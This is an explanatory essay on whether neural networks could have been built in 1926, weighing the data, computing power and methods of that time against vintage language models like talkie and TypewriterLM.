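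*Parole Prediction* (Schuessler, 1955) describes how Burgess took the records of 3,000 men, with equal numbers from three prisons, and sorted them by 21 factors, including type of offence, number of associates and nationality. A man got one point for each factor on which he belonged to a group that violated parole less often than average. Burgess then calculated the violation rate for each range of scores. In his published table of 1,000 men, 1.5% of those with 16 or more points violated parole, compared with 76% of those with two to four points.

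The range is wide, but most men had scores in between. Of the 1,000 men, 285 violated parole, so predicting that everyone would succeed makes 285 mistakes. Predicting failure for the 110 men with six points or fewer, and success for everyone else, makes 243 mistakes, or 15% fewer. This is close to the average reduction of 16% that Lloyd Ohlin and Otis Dudley Duncan found in 22 such tables in 1949.

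Burgess also tested the scores on the same men whose records had determined the points, so the result overstates how well they would work on others. In the 1930s Barkev Sanders made a table from the records of 5,683 federal prisoners and tried it on 2,838 men released in the following six months. Violation rates rose steadily as the scores got worse in the first group, but were erratic in the second. Later researchers found that Illinois's table went out of date as violation rates fell.

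Better arithmetic helped little. George Vold reported in 1931 that giving the factors different weights ranked men in nearly the same order as giving each factor one point. When Bernard Kirby chose and weighted the factors by least squares in 1954, he made only 10% fewer errors than he would have by predicting the same outcome for every man. Schuessler concluded that the problem was the available information, which did not distinguish violators from other men sharply enough, rather than the method. By the test for a bottleneck, the missing input was better information about each man, not simply data on more men.

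Illinois used the scores anyway. Stevenson and Cox report that Burgess's tool helped decide parole for decades and that people still use his method of adding up points.

### A network in the notation of 1926

None of these models could represent one factor's effect depending on another unless the analyst added a term for it. The smallest example is a task that Rosenblatt's single layer couldn't learn, giving 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1 and 0 otherwise. The curves in Smith's manual can't solve it either. They predict f(x₁) + g(x₂), where f and g can have any shape. Adding the predictions for the two cases that should give 1 shows that f(0) + f(1) + g(0) + g(1) must equal 2, but adding those for the other two cases shows that the same sum must equal 0.

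A network with two layers can do it. Let s be the logistic curve, and let two neurons each take both inputs:

h₁ = s(u₁₁x₁ + u₁₂x₂ + c₁)

h₂ = s(u₂₁x₁ + u₂₂x₂ + c₂)

prediction = v₁h₁ + v₂h₂ + d

The network has nine parameters. If all four u's are 20, c₁ is −10 and c₂ is −30, then h₁ is close to 1 when at least one input is 1, and h₂ is close to 1 only when both are. With v₁ = 1, v₂ = −1 and d = 0, the prediction is h₁ − h₂, which is almost exactly right in all four cases.

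To learn these numbers by gradient descent, let y be the right answer, let the loss be (prediction − y)², and write e for 2 × (prediction − y). The chain rule gives these rates:

- for d: e
- for v₁: e × h₁
- for c₁: e × v₁ × h₁(1 − h₁)
- for u₁₁: e × v₁ × h₁(1 − h₁) × x₁

The other rates have the same form. A small change in u₁₁ changes the neuron's sum by x₁ times as much. Multiplying that by the curve's slope gives the change in the neuron's output, multiplying by v₁ gives the change in the prediction, and multiplying by e gives the change in the loss.

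If the inputs are x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, the right answer is 1. The starting values are u₁₁ = 1, u₂₁ = −1, v₁ = 1 and v₂ = −1, with c₁, c₂ and d all at 0. The weights on x₂ have no effect, since x₂ is 0. Then h₁ is 0.731, h₂ is 0.269, the prediction is 0.462 and the loss is 0.289. The value of e is −1.076, and both curves have a slope of 0.197. The rates are −1.076 for d, −0.786 for v₁, −0.289 for v₂, −0.212 for u₁₁ and c₁, and +0.212 for u₂₁ and c₂. One step of gradient descent, which subtracts 0.1 times each rate from the corresponding value, raises the prediction to 0.652 and lowers the loss to 0.121.

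Leibniz's rule, Verhulst's curve and Cauchy's method are enough for the whole calculation, and a student with a table of exponentials could have done it in 1926. In *LLMs Are Simpler Than You Think*, an episode of the podcast Into the Impossible, the mathematician Terence Tao similarly says that the mathematics needed to train and run a large language model "is not that complicated", and that an undergraduate who knows matrix multiplication and a little calculus has the necessary background.

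### What was missing

Statisticians of the time had little reason to put one fitted function inside another. Wright's diagrams had several stages, but the relations between them were all linear. In the early 1920s the physicists Wilhelm Lenz and Ernst Ising studied a model of magnetism in which many connected units influence each other until they settle into a stable state. Schmidhuber calls this model the first recurrent network, but nobody fitted its connections to data.

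An analyst could also solve small problems more easily by adding products of inputs to the list of factors. For example, the formula x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂ gives 1 when exactly one input is 1, and least squares can find its coefficients once x₁x₂ is on the list. Burgess's 21 factors have only 210 such pairs, but the list becomes unmanageable with more inputs, since 100 inputs have 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triples. Learned intermediate quantities such as h₁ and h₂ are therefore much more useful for pictures and sound, which have thousands of inputs, than for a table of corn measurements.

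An efficient order for the calculation was missing too. In a two-layer network, it is easy to see that the rates for c₁ and u₁₁ share most of their factors. In a deeper network, writing out each rate in full becomes impractical. With five layers of ten neurons and a single output, a weight in the first layer affects the output through 10⁴ different paths, so its rate is a sum of 10,000 products. Backpropagation, which dates from 1970, takes about 400 multiplications to compute the shared factors for all the first-layer weights.

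A close relative of backpropagation was already in use for artillery. In 1919 the American mathematician Gilbert Bliss showed how to find the effect on a shell's range of small changes in wind or air density along its path. His method solves a related set of equations once, backwards from the point of impact, instead of recalculating the trajectory for each change. Someone who knew this work and wanted to train a deep network might well have seen the connection, but nobody wanted to train one, which was the more serious difficulty.

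Several layers can even be trained without backpropagation, as Alexey Ivakhnenko and Valentin Lapa showed in Ukraine in 1965. They fitted one layer by regression, used its outputs as the inputs to the next, and removed units that did not help on a separate set of data. By 1971 Ivakhnenko had a network with eight layers. Smith's readers could have carried out this kind of regression, so the lack of an efficient way to compute gradients cannot fully explain why there were no deep networks in 1926.

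The greatest obstacle was probably that nobody expected a model with a huge number of parameters to predict new cases. Fisher wrote in 1922 that the purpose of statistics was to replace a mass of data with relatively few quantities. Two years later he studied how rainfall affected wheat at Rothamsted, an English research station. *Fisher Lecture* (2007) explains that the number of potentially relevant weather measurements could easily exceed the number of years of crop records. A regression on all of them would have overfitted. Researchers commonly plotted each measurement against yield and kept only the promising ones, but Fisher built a model carefully suited to the problem.

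This caution was sensible, since most datasets of the time were small. Fisher had no theory to predict that large models could succeed on bigger datasets, and there is still no good theory of when they will. In the episode, Tao says that language models do surprisingly well on some tasks and badly on others, and that nobody has even good rules of thumb for predicting which. He thinks part of the reason is that mathematicians understand completely random data and highly regular data but have no good theory for what lies between, such as English text. If people can learn what large models do only by building them, researchers in 1926 had no way to learn that such models could succeed, because they lacked the means to run the experiments.

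The components therefore existed, but nobody had combined them. The most direct evidence that people could have done so would be a document from before about 1930 in which somebody fitted one function inside another, with unmeasured intermediate quantities. Schmidhuber, who is keen to find early precedents, gives none before Rosenblatt's networks of 1958, in which only the last layer learned. Another approach would be to train a language model only on text from before 1926, give it a problem that ordinary regression can't solve, and see whether it proposes learned layers without a hint. Success would show that the step was natural for somebody with the knowledge of the time, although a model has an advantage over a statistician because it can try thousands of answers.

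A statistician who stumbled on the combination in 1926, and so invented a neural network, might still have dropped it if it predicted no better than adding up points. Researchers could check this by training a small layered model on records from the period, such as Burgess's, and testing it on men released later. Kirby's small gain from least squares suggests that the model would not clearly beat Burgess's count of points, at least with those 21 factors.

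## Whether enough data existed by 1926

Burgess's 3,000 parole records were a tiny part of what people had put on paper by 1926. Libraries held millions of books, newspapers and journals, the kind of writing that language models mainly learn from. Nobody has to label this text, because the model learns to predict the next word, which is already in the text.

A vintage language model, which learns only from text written before a chosen date, can show whether the writing of the time was good enough to train one. Its makers use modern methods and computers, so only the data is old. If the model works about as well as one trained on recent text, a shortage of writing was not the bottleneck.

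### A model trained on text from before 1931

In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe the largest vintage language model they know of. The model has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English from books, newspapers, periodicals, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. That is similar to the amount OpenAI used for GPT-3 in 2020, which was about 300 billion tokens. They used text only up to the end of 1930 because American copyright has expired on works up to that date.

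They also trained a "modern twin" on FineWeb, a collection of recent web pages, with the same network design and amount of arithmetic. The twin did better on average, but the two models scored similarly on basic tests of language understanding and numeracy. Talkie was further behind on tests of knowledge, and about half of that gap disappeared when the researchers removed questions that were anachronistic for 1930. They suspect the rest is due to errors in transcribing the old pages and to differences in subject matter.

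This comparison is better evidence than most of the history of AI provides, because the method and compute stayed the same and only the data changed. It suggests that a network learns English, and how to handle numbers, about as well from English prose from before 1931 as from the web.

Old text is much less useful for tasks that people had not yet invented. Levine and colleagues tested pairs of vintage and modern models on Python programming, giving them a few sample programs to learn from and 100 attempts at each problem. The vintage models solved far fewer problems, and their correct answers were all single lines or small changes to one of the samples. For example, given a function that shifts every letter five places along the alphabet, talkie wrote the reverse function by changing a plus sign to a minus. The scores rose slowly as the models got bigger. This result is only weak evidence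 against the data of 1926, because nobody needed Python programs then.

Reaching later scientific ideas from old text is harder too. As 张 reports in *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (2026), published in China's *Science and Technology Daily*, Michael Hla trained a model on text from before 1900 and gave it observations that had led physicists to quantum theory and relativity. The model once answered that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to the idea of light quanta, but it mostly failed, imitating the language of old physics without connecting the phenomena. We cannot tell from the experiment whether the texts, the model's size or the method caused the failures.

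Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens of historical text. They think this would be enough to train a model about as capable as GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT. The estimate is preliminary. They hoped to begin testing it with a larger model, at the level of GPT-3, in summer 2026, but that model seems to be late. In mid-September they still listed it as their next step, and 张, writing on 21 September, mentions only the existing model.

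### Earlier limits and other languages

Talkie's texts run four years past 1926, but other models have earlier cutoffs. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained TypewriterLM, a model with 7.24 billion parameters, on 54 billion tokens of English from 1700 to 1913. Nearly 98% of the text comes from books in Harvard's library. The dataset was too small for a model of this size, so the team made about two and a half passes through it during training.

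The team compared the vintage models with two modern ones, GPT-2 XL (OpenAI's largest model of 2019) and Qwen3-4B (a small Chinese model of 2025). ARC consists of school science questions, split into an easy and a hard set. In HellaSwag, the model picks the most plausible continuation of a short description, usually of an everyday activity. Nearly all the questions have four options, so guessing gets about 25% right.

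| Model | Text up to | Parameters (billions) | ARC, easy (%) | ARC, hard (%) | HellaSwag (%) | HellaSwag in older prose (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.24 | 43.3 | 27.9 | 36.1 | 40.0 |
| talkie | 1930 | 13 | 55.8 | 35.6 | 49.8 | 52.3 |
| GPT-2 XL | 2019 | 1.55 | 50.8 | 28.2 | 48.8 | 41.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 2025 | 4 | 77.4 | 51.6 | 65.9 | 54.0 |

Talkie does at least as well as GPT-2 XL on every test, but it has more than eight times as many parameters. TypewriterLM scores clearly below GPT-2 XL on two of the three original tests. It ties GPT-2 XL on the hard science questions, which Luo and colleagues take as a sign of real reasoning ability, but the tie is weak evidence because both models score only about three points above guessing.

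For the last column, the team kept the HellaSwag questions about timeless activities such as cooking and fishing, and used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 to rewrite some of them in the prose of about 1800. TypewriterLM's score rose and GPT-2 XL's fell, leaving the two almost level. Talkie came within two points of Qwen3-4B, mainly because Qwen3-4B did so much worse on old prose. Part of the vintage models' apparent weakness therefore comes from tests written in modern English, but Qwen3-4B remains far ahead of Talkie on science.

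Economic historians in Zurich and Cologne trained Ranke-4B, a family of 4-billion-parameter models with cutoff dates from 1913 to 1946, on 80 billion tokens. Luo and colleagues left the family out of their comparison, so it is mainly further evidence that researchers can collect tens of billions of tokens from this period.

Few languages have as much old text available as English. Kocur (2026), in *Wieszcz-XIX*, collected Polish text from 1800 to 1918 until searching the Internet Archive's catalogue turned up nothing more. The collection contains 3.1 billion words, or 6.7 billion tokens, about a fortieth of the size of talkie's. It lacks some of the best Polish newspapers because the national library's copies were unavailable at the time. At about 20 tokens per parameter, which is a common rule of thumb and also talkie's ratio, the Polish collection is enough for a model of about 340 million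 parameters, less than a quarter the size of GPT-2 XL.

### Later facts and modern help

The vintage models contain some information from after their cutoff dates. Talkie can identify Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936, name New Deal laws, and give some information about the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* explains that such information can enter through later editions, such as a 1960 edition of a 1925 book that may have a new preface. Luo and colleagues traced some of TypewriterLM's errors to journals that the library catalogue dates by their first issue, so a journal founded before 1913 could bring in a volume about the US Civil Rights Act of 1964.

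The leaks appear to be small. Luo and colleagues questioned talkie's chat version on 1,025 events after 1930, and its answers showed real knowledge of only 0.9% of them, compared with 53.3% of events before its cutoff. Questions about famous events would miss subtler traces, such as modern attitudes in an editor's introduction. Still, leaks on this scale are unlikely to explain why talkie nearly equals its twin in language and numeracy.

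Talkie's chat version had more help, including from modern AI models. After pretraining, a model only continues a text, so its makers must train it further to answer questions. Levine and colleagues began with old books with a regular structure, such as etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopedias. Then they had Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge talkie's answers, and the average rating for following instructions rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5. Finally, they trained it on conversations between talkie and a larger Claude model. They acknowledge that this introduced modern habits, and an earlier version produced "listicles" after going through the process.

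In Luo and colleagues' test, the chat version gave the correct year and some real information for 34.5% of events before its cutoff, compared with 2.9% for the version without chat training. This training may only have taught talkie to answer questions about things it already knew, but some of the knowledge could have come from Claude. The comparison with the modern twin avoids this problem because it uses models without chat training.

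People in 1926 could have done some of Claude's work. Luo and colleagues used only about 1,000 examples for one version of TypewriterLM, and the answers were built from the words of old documents. A Claude model wrote most of the questions, but a few clerks could have written 1,000 within weeks. This version of TypewriterLM did not follow instructions as well as talkie did. Rating many thousands of a model's answers would have taken more people, but it would still have been much less work than preparing the text.

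### Copying the text

All the text was on paper, and Levine and colleagues needed it in digital form to train a model on it. The usual method is optical character recognition (OCR), in which a program identifies the letters in a scanned page. The results can be poor. In a page from *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz*, "emerald green" came out as "e^merald ^reen".

In one experiment, models trained on conventional OCR of old texts had only 30% of the learning efficiency of models trained with equal compute on human transcriptions of the same texts, averaged over 63 tests. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to about 70%. Newer programs read old pages more accurately, but they sometimes insert modern facts. Kocur found that only 0.68% of characters were wrong in legible Polish passages, but 45% of the passages sampled were beyond correction.

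A typist of 1926 with the book open on the desk would have avoided most of these errors. The difficulty would have been the amount of work:

- An English token is about three quarters of a word, so 260 billion tokens is about 195 billion words.
- At 40 words a minute, a typist copies 2,400 words an hour, so the job takes about 81 million hours.
- At 2,000 hours a year, that is about 40,600 years of work for one typist.

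The estimate is rough, because forty words a minute is hard to keep up all day and a second typist would have to check the work. But clean text is more useful for training. If the 70% figure means that 70 clean words teach a model as much as 100 words of cleaned OCR, the job falls to about 28,000 typist-years. This is only a guess, because Levine and colleagues compared the two versions at equal compute. TypewriterLM's 54 billion tokens would take about 8,400 typist-years, and Kocur's Polish collection about 650.

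The United States had enough typists. Its 1920 census counted about 615,000 stenographers and typists, so a ten-year project with 4,000 typists would have employed less than 1% of the profession. But few organizations could have managed such a project. The census was one of the largest clerical operations of the time, and its peak headquarters staff of about 6,300 would have needed more than six years to type talkie's text.

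Somebody would also have to transfer the typed text to punched cards or tape before a machine could use it. The census office had used punched cards since 1890, one for each person, with holes for facts such as age, sex and occupation. Standard commercial cards in 1926 had 45 columns, each with room for one digit. Even if a column could hold a letter, a card would hold only seven or eight words, and talkie's text would fill about 26 billion cards. That is roughly 250 times as many as the 1920 census needed to count 106 million people.

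There was a cheaper way to get new text. Telegraph operators already punched messages into paper tape, and printers set many books with the Monotype system, in which a keyboard operator punched the text into a paper ribbon that controlled the type-casting machine. Collecting these ribbons would have provided the text in coded form without paying for any typing. IBM's speech group later got its legal testimony in much the same way. But ribbons could not have supplied the older books that make up much of the vintage collections.

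### What a smaller project could have collected

Useful work on language can sometimes be done with millions of words rather than billions. The IBM group started with 1.5 million words of patents, which one typist could have copied in about four months. Copying the group's 100 million words of legal testimony would have taken about 21 typist-years, which a large company or government office could have afforded in 1926.

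Some people did process text on this scale. In the 1890s, Friedrich Kaeding and a large team of assistants counted how often each word occurred in about 11 million words of German, to help improve shorthand. In 1921, the psychologist Edward Thorndike published a list of the 10,000 most common English words for use in schools, based on a count of about 4.5 million words. A simple model for predicting words could have started from similar counts of two- and three-word sequences. Translation data also existed, since the Canadian parliament was already publishing its debates in English and French.

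Typists and card punchers could therefore have solved the IBM group's shortage of text fifty years earlier, but nobody had a reason to hire them to copy 100 million words. Word counts were used for shorthand and spelling lessons, which required far less text.

Records about people were much closer to being usable. By 1926 governments, railways and insurance companies had large numbers of punched cards, and machines could sort and count them. Life insurers also had natural labels, because they eventually learned when each policyholder died. A statistician predicting deaths from age, weight and occupation could have had far more cases than Burgess's 3,000. But records like these contain only a few facts about each person, and the parole studies suggest that better methods gain little from such facts. Neural networks would therefore probably have helped least with the data that was easiest to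 use.

### Pictures and sound

Photographs were common in 1926, but nobody had sorted a million of them by what they showed. Someone would also have had to convert each picture into a list of numbers, 65,536 of them for a greyscale picture of 256 × 256 points. A clerk who measured and wrote down one number every two seconds would need about 36 hours per picture, and about 22,000 years of working time for as many pictures as the ImageNet competition used.

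In the early 1920s newspapers began sending photographs across the Atlantic by the Bartlane system, which coded each point as one of five shades of grey on punched tape. The system could have converted pictures much faster than clerks, but people would still have had to find and label pictures of every kind of object. Without web searches like Fei-Fei Li's, they would have had to go through picture archives by hand or send out photographers.

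A few large labelled collections existed for narrow purposes. The US government's new fingerprint bureau began in 1924 with about 810,000 records. At Harvard's observatory, Annie Jump Cannon had used photographic plates to classify about 225,000 stars by the pattern of lines in their light, and the catalogue was complete by 1924. The stars are perhaps the best candidate for machine learning in 1926. If 100 measurements were enough to describe each pattern, the catalogue would contain 22.5 million numbers, which would take one clerk about six years at two seconds each. But Cannon could classify as many as three stars a minute by eye. Calculating a network's answer by hand would have been much slower, so the data alone would not have made the method worthwhile.

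Speech data would have been even harder to collect. Telephone-quality sound takes about 8,000 numbers a second to represent, so a clerk writing one number every two seconds would need about eight years to write down one hour of speech. Electrical recording had only become commercial in 1925, and most records were of music. Speech recognition also needs an accurate transcript of each recording, and nobody had close to the hundreds of hours of transcribed speech used to train Sphinx II.

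Whether enough data existed therefore depends on the task. For pictures of everyday objects and for speech, not enough existed in any form. For English, the vintage models are strong evidence that people had written enough to train a capable language model, though almost none of it was in a form that a machine could use. Converting all of it was physically possible but would have taken a national effort, which nobody would have paid for without first seeing a smaller model succeed. Even with every word on punched tape, training talkie would still have taken about 2 × 10²² FLOP. A sponsor in 1926 could realistically have bought between a million and 100 million words of clean text, and its usefulness would have depended on how much arithmetic people could do with it.

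## How much calculation was possible in 1926

In 1926 a computer was a person employed to do arithmetic with pencil and paper, printed tables or a desk calculator. Observatories, insurers, armies and statistical laboratories employed computers, and some scientists did their own calculations. Fisher spent "innumerable hours at his desk calculator", according to the University of Adelaide's *Rothamsted Experimental Station 1919-1933*.

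*Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (Nordhaus 2007) compares machines with a person working by hand, who takes about 7 seconds to add two five-digit numbers and 80 seconds to multiply them. Calculating machines were common by 1926. Manufacturers had made about 910,000 by 1920, most of them in the previous ten years. In a 1909 comparison by the manufacturer Burroughs, a clerk took nine minutes to add a column of figures by hand and a minute and a half with an adding machine. But nearly all commercial machines could only add, so their operators had to multiply by repeated addition. The best machines before the Second World War were between 10 and 100 times as fast as hand calculation, though estimates for individual machines differ by as much as a factor of three. As late as 1946, a Japanese abacus champion beat an American soldier with an electric calculator in four contests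 out of five.

Punched-card machines were quick but could perform few kinds of operation. In a government test in 1889, Herman Hollerith's tabulator counted 10,491 cards in five and a half hours, or about one every two seconds. Later tabulators could add numbers punched on the cards, which is enough to produce the sums of products that regression needs. Suppose three cards carry the pairs (3, 5), (1, 4) and (2, 6), whose products add up to 31. A clerk can sort the cards by the first number, then add the second numbers for all cards with a first number of at least 3, then at least 2, then at least 1. The totals are 5, 11 and 15, which also add up to 31.

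This trick helps much less with a neural network. Regression needs each sum only once, but a network's outputs change whenever its weights do, so somebody would have to punch new cards for every pass through the data.

### Richardson's forecast

The British mathematician Lewis Fry Richardson tried one of the most ambitious hand calculations of the period. While driving an ambulance in France during the First World War, he worked out how the pressure and wind at two places should have changed over a few hours on 20 May 1910. Richardson (1922), in *Weather Prediction by Numerical Process*, says this took him "the best part of six weeks", with "a heap of hay in a cold rest billet" as his office.

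NASA Earth Observatory's *Towards Numerical Prediction* calls the forecast wildly inaccurate. The meteorologist Peter Lynch (1993), in *Richardson's Forecast-factory*, blames faulty starting data and says the method was essentially the one forecasters use today. With better data, the forecast would therefore have been more accurate, but it would still have come far too late.

Richardson thought a practised person could work ten times faster than he had. At that speed, 32 people would need three hours to calculate three hours of weather at two points. He multiplied by 2,000 to cover the globe and got 64,000 people. He imagined them in a round hall with a map of the world on its walls. Each would work on one equation for one region and display the results on small signs for the neighbours to read. The person in charge would stand in a central pulpit and shine a rosy light on regions that were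 ahead and a blue light on those behind.

Lynch checked Richardson's figures. Thirty-two people working for three hours do 96 hours of work, so Richardson, at a tenth of their speed, needed about 960 hours. He could have finished in six weeks only by working day and night, and Lynch thinks he more likely spent ten hours a week on it for two years. Lynch also found that 64,000 people would cover only the northern hemisphere outside the tropics. The whole globe would need 204,800, and a forecast that ran usefully ahead of the weather would need over a million.

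Even a team of 64,000 human computers would have been far larger than any that existed. The Mathematical Tables Project, one of the largest, began in New York in 1938 and had about 450 people at its peak.

### Three estimates

Suppose a person takes ten seconds to do one step, which is one multiplication and one addition. In a working year of 2,000 hours, one person completes 720,000 steps and Richardson's hall completes 46 billion.

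A step with five-digit numbers takes 87 seconds by hand, according to Nordhaus's figures, but neural networks often work with less precision. Multiplying two-digit numbers takes 4 single-digit products instead of 25, which would cut the multiplication time from 80 seconds to about 13, and a desk calculator or printed multiplication table would save more. Ten seconds per step is therefore a reasonable estimate for the arithmetic alone, but an optimistic one for the whole job because it leaves no time for copying or checking.

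The smallest case is a single neuron with ten inputs that learns from 300 examples. Each example takes ten steps to calculate the output and ten to correct the weights, so one pass takes 6,000 steps, or about two working days. Ten passes take 167 hours, or about four working weeks. This was an ordinary amount of work at the time. According to the University of Pennsylvania's *The Need for Speed*, calculating the path of one artillery shell with a desk calculator took 12 hours, and armies needed many such paths. Linear regression on the same 300 examples would take about 20,000 steps, or 54 hours.

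The second case is the network that LeCun, Boser and colleagues (1989), in *Backpropagation Applied to Handwritten Zip Code Recognition*, trained to read digits from American mail. It had 64,660 connections, although many of them shared a weight, and it went through 7,291 images 23 times. Calculating the output takes one step per connection, and backpropagation takes about two more:

3 × 64,660 × 7,291 × 23 ≈ 3.3 × 10¹⁰ steps

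Training the network would take one person about 45,000 years. Richardson's hall would need eight to nine months, and the Mathematical Tables Project would need a century. Karpathy, an AI researcher who re-created the network in 2022, reports that the original training took three days on a Sun workstation, or about 125,000 steps a second.

Training Talkie, which has 13 billion parameters, on 260 billion tokens took about 2 × 10²² operations, or 10²² steps of two operations each. The hall would need about 220 billion years to do this, 16 times the age of the universe. All two billion people alive in 1926, working together, would have needed seven million years.

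| Model | Steps to train | Training time, Richardson's hall | Steps for one answer | Time for one answer, one person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One neuron | 60,000 | Seconds, if the work could be divided perfectly | 10 | Under 2 minutes |
| Digit reader | 3.3 × 10¹⁰ | 8 to 9 months | 64,660 | 4.5 weeks |
| Talkie | 10²² | 220 billion years | 1.3 × 10¹⁰ | 18,000 years |

The time needed to use a trained model, shown in the last column, matters as much as the training time. If the US Post Office had had the digit reader's trained weights in 1926, a clerk would have needed more than a month to read one digit with them, but could have read the whole address by eye in seconds. With talkie's trained weights, the entire hall would have needed more than three months to produce each token.

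Electrical circuits could have done part of the arithmetic. Widrow and Hoff's first Adaline added up its weighted inputs as electrical signals, so nobody had to calculate the sum, and its switches, variable resistors and voltmeters were all available in 1926. A similar circuit for the digit reader would have needed about 65,000 resistors and an amplifier for each of roughly a thousand neurons. This might have been possible for a company that built telephone exchanges. However, people would still have had to find the right settings, and adjusting them by hand is practical for a few dozen weights but not for thousands.

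### When machines became fast enough

Nordhaus finds that computing improved by about 3% a year, roughly as fast as the rest of the economy, until the trend changed abruptly in about 1944. At that rate, it would take about 470 years to get from a person who takes ten seconds a step to the Sun workstation, which was about 1.25 million times as fast. After 1945 the cost of a calculation halved roughly every two years, and after 1980 about every 13 months. Coyle and Hampton (2023), in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, find that the cost kept falling rapidly into this century and that the decline slowed only from the mid-2010s.

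ENIAC, the American electronic computer that went into use in 1945, could do about 330 steps a second with ten-digit numbers. It could have trained the single neuron in three minutes, but the digit reader would have taken about three years of continuous running. ENIAC could also store only twenty numbers at a time, while the digit reader's network had 9,760 separate weights.

Sun rated its workstation at 10 MIPS. At 1 MIPS, the speed available to AI programs from the 1960s according to Moravec, the same training would have taken about a month. The best-equipped laboratories could have done the digit reader's arithmetic about twenty years before LeCun's group trained it, although few would have given one experiment a month on a machine that cost millions.

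The fastest supercomputer of June 1993 would have needed about 11,000 years to train talkie, and the fastest of November 2006 a little over two. IBM's Roadrunner, which in 2008 became the first to pass 10¹⁵ operations a second, could have finished in under eight months. These figures assume that the machines ran at their best test speed throughout, which they could not have done in practice. Even so, the largest computers could have done talkie's arithmetic in a practical amount of time at least several years before anyone invented the transformer.

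### Small networks on old computers

Hobbyists have recently tested what old computers could do with methods that came later. In *ATTN/11* (2026), the programmer dbrll describes a transformer for the PDP-11, a minicomputer of the 1970s. The model has one layer and 1,216 parameters, and it learns to reverse a sequence of eight digits. Training took 350 steps, or about five and a half minutes on a real PDP-11/34A.

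The first version would have taken an estimated six and a half hours on the same kind of machine, so training became about 70 times faster. Part of the speedup came from choosing a separate step size by hand for each group of weights. Most of the rest came from rewriting the program in the machine's own instructions, using whole-number arithmetic and looking up exponentials as if in a printed table instead of calculating them.

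An earlier program by dbrll, XORTRAN, uses backpropagation to learn the two-input task that Rosenblatt's single layer could not learn. It is written for the IBM 1130, a computer released in 1965, five years before Linnainmaa described backpropagation in general form.

These programs show that computers were powerful enough to demonstrate learned layers in the 1960s and attention in the 1970s. The transformer learned a general rule rather than a list of answers, since it trained on at most 350 of the 100 million possible eight-digit sequences.

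Neither program shows that such networks would have been useful. Hackaday's *Training A Transformer With 1970s-era Technology* points out that reversing a list is trivial for an ordinary program. The examples are also unlimited, free of errors and take no work to collect, unlike parole records or photographs of handwriting. dbrll also knew from the start that attention could solve the task, and tested the arithmetic on a modern computer before writing the final version. A researcher in 1975 would have had to discover the design on the slow machine, which is the difficulty Gwern emphasizes.

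The transformer, which writes eight digits backwards, is small enough to consider training by hand. Each forward and backward pass takes about 28,000 steps, so 350 passes take about ten million steps, or 14 years of work for one person. A team of 14 could have done it in a year in 1926. The other task is easier, because its nine-parameter network takes about 27 steps per example. The 100,000 repetitions that Minsky thought typical would take one person almost four years, while 1,000 repetitions would take 75 hours, or nearly two working weeks.

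### What people could have learned by hand

A generous sponsor might have paid for ten person-years of calculation, or 7.2 million steps. If training took three steps per weight for each example and 20 passes through the data, the number of weights times the number of examples could be at most 120,000. That would allow, for example, 100 weights and 1,200 examples. A network with 1,000 weights could learn from only 120 examples and would almost certainly overfit.

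More data would have helped only a little. The sponsor could have replaced the 20 passes through 1,200 examples with a single pass through 24,000, since a network usually learns more from new examples than from repeated ones, but nobody would have had time to use more than that. For Burgess's 3,000 parole records, a network with 21 inputs and a layer of five neurons has 116 parameters, and 50 passes would take about 73 person-years. The real figure would be lower, because multiplying by the yes-or-no factors takes no work, but it would still be much more work than the counting Burgess used to get his scores.

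Counting methods could have used much more data. To build IBM's trigram model from its 1.5 million words of laser patents, clerks would give each word in the 1,000-word vocabulary a three-digit number and punch one card for every sequence of three words. At 200 cards an hour, that is almost four years' work for one operator. A sorting machine of 1925 handled about 450 cards a minute and sorted by one digit at a time, so sorting the cards by all nine digits would take nine passes, or about 500 hours. The clerks could then count identical sequences. Twice as much text would take about twice as much work and give better estimates, so a shortage of text on punched cards would have limited this kind of model.

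Using the counts to recognize speech takes much more calculation. IBM's 1984 system took a mainframe all night to recognize each sentence. Even if the mainframe ran at only 1 million instructions per second, eight hours would come to about 29 billion instructions, almost as many as the steps needed to train the digit reader.

People calculating by hand in 1926 could have fitted regressions, trained single artificial neurons, compiled tables of counts and perhaps trained a network with about a hundred weights. They could not have trained neural networks to read handwriting, recognize speech or write English, however much data they had.

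## How results improve with more data

People calculating by hand had no way to find out how much their methods would improve with more data. With a computer, researchers can measure this in a simple experiment by running the same method on different amounts of data and counting the errors. Several have done this with methods that were already old, which comes close to testing whether a lack of data had held those methods back.

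### Choosing between confusable words

In *Scaling to Very Very Large Corpora for Natural Language Disambiguation* (2001), Banko and Brill wanted to improve a grammar checker at Microsoft. Before working on new learning methods, they tried giving existing ones far more text. The program had to choose between words that people often confuse, such as "then" and "than", or "weather" and "whether". No one had to label the examples by hand, because well-edited text already has the right word in place. Other researchers had trained on a million words or less. Banko and Brill collected a billion, and tested each method on a separate million words from the *Wall Street Journal*.

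Their simplest method only counts neighbouring words. To fill the gap in "better ___ nothing", it looks up whether "then" or "than" appeared more often between those two words in the training text. If that combination never appeared, it checks which word usually follows "better", then which usually comes before "nothing", and finally picks the more common word. In a companion paper, *Mitigating the Paucity-of-Data Problem*, Banko and Brill report that this method with 10 million words beat every other method with 1 million. Even the worst of their five methods overtook the best once it had about 20 times as much text.

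Accuracy was still rising at a billion words, and each tenfold increase in data added roughly the same number of percentage points. A chart that stopped at a million words had seemed to show the improvement levelling off, so someone who had seen only that chart would have sensibly decided to work on the method instead of gathering more data.

The choice of method still mattered. The counting method was among the best at a million words and the worst at a billion, so researchers who compared methods on a small dataset could choose one that did poorly with more data. Computing power mattered too, since one of the five methods couldn't run on more than 100 million words. Banko and Brill also looked at a sample of the errors that one method still made after a billion words. In 57% of them, the sentence contained a helpful word that the program had never seen in training, so more text might have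 fixed the error. In another 42%, the nearby words were not enough to determine the answer, so more text would not have helped a program that looked only at those words. Today's language models use a different method that takes in the whole passage.

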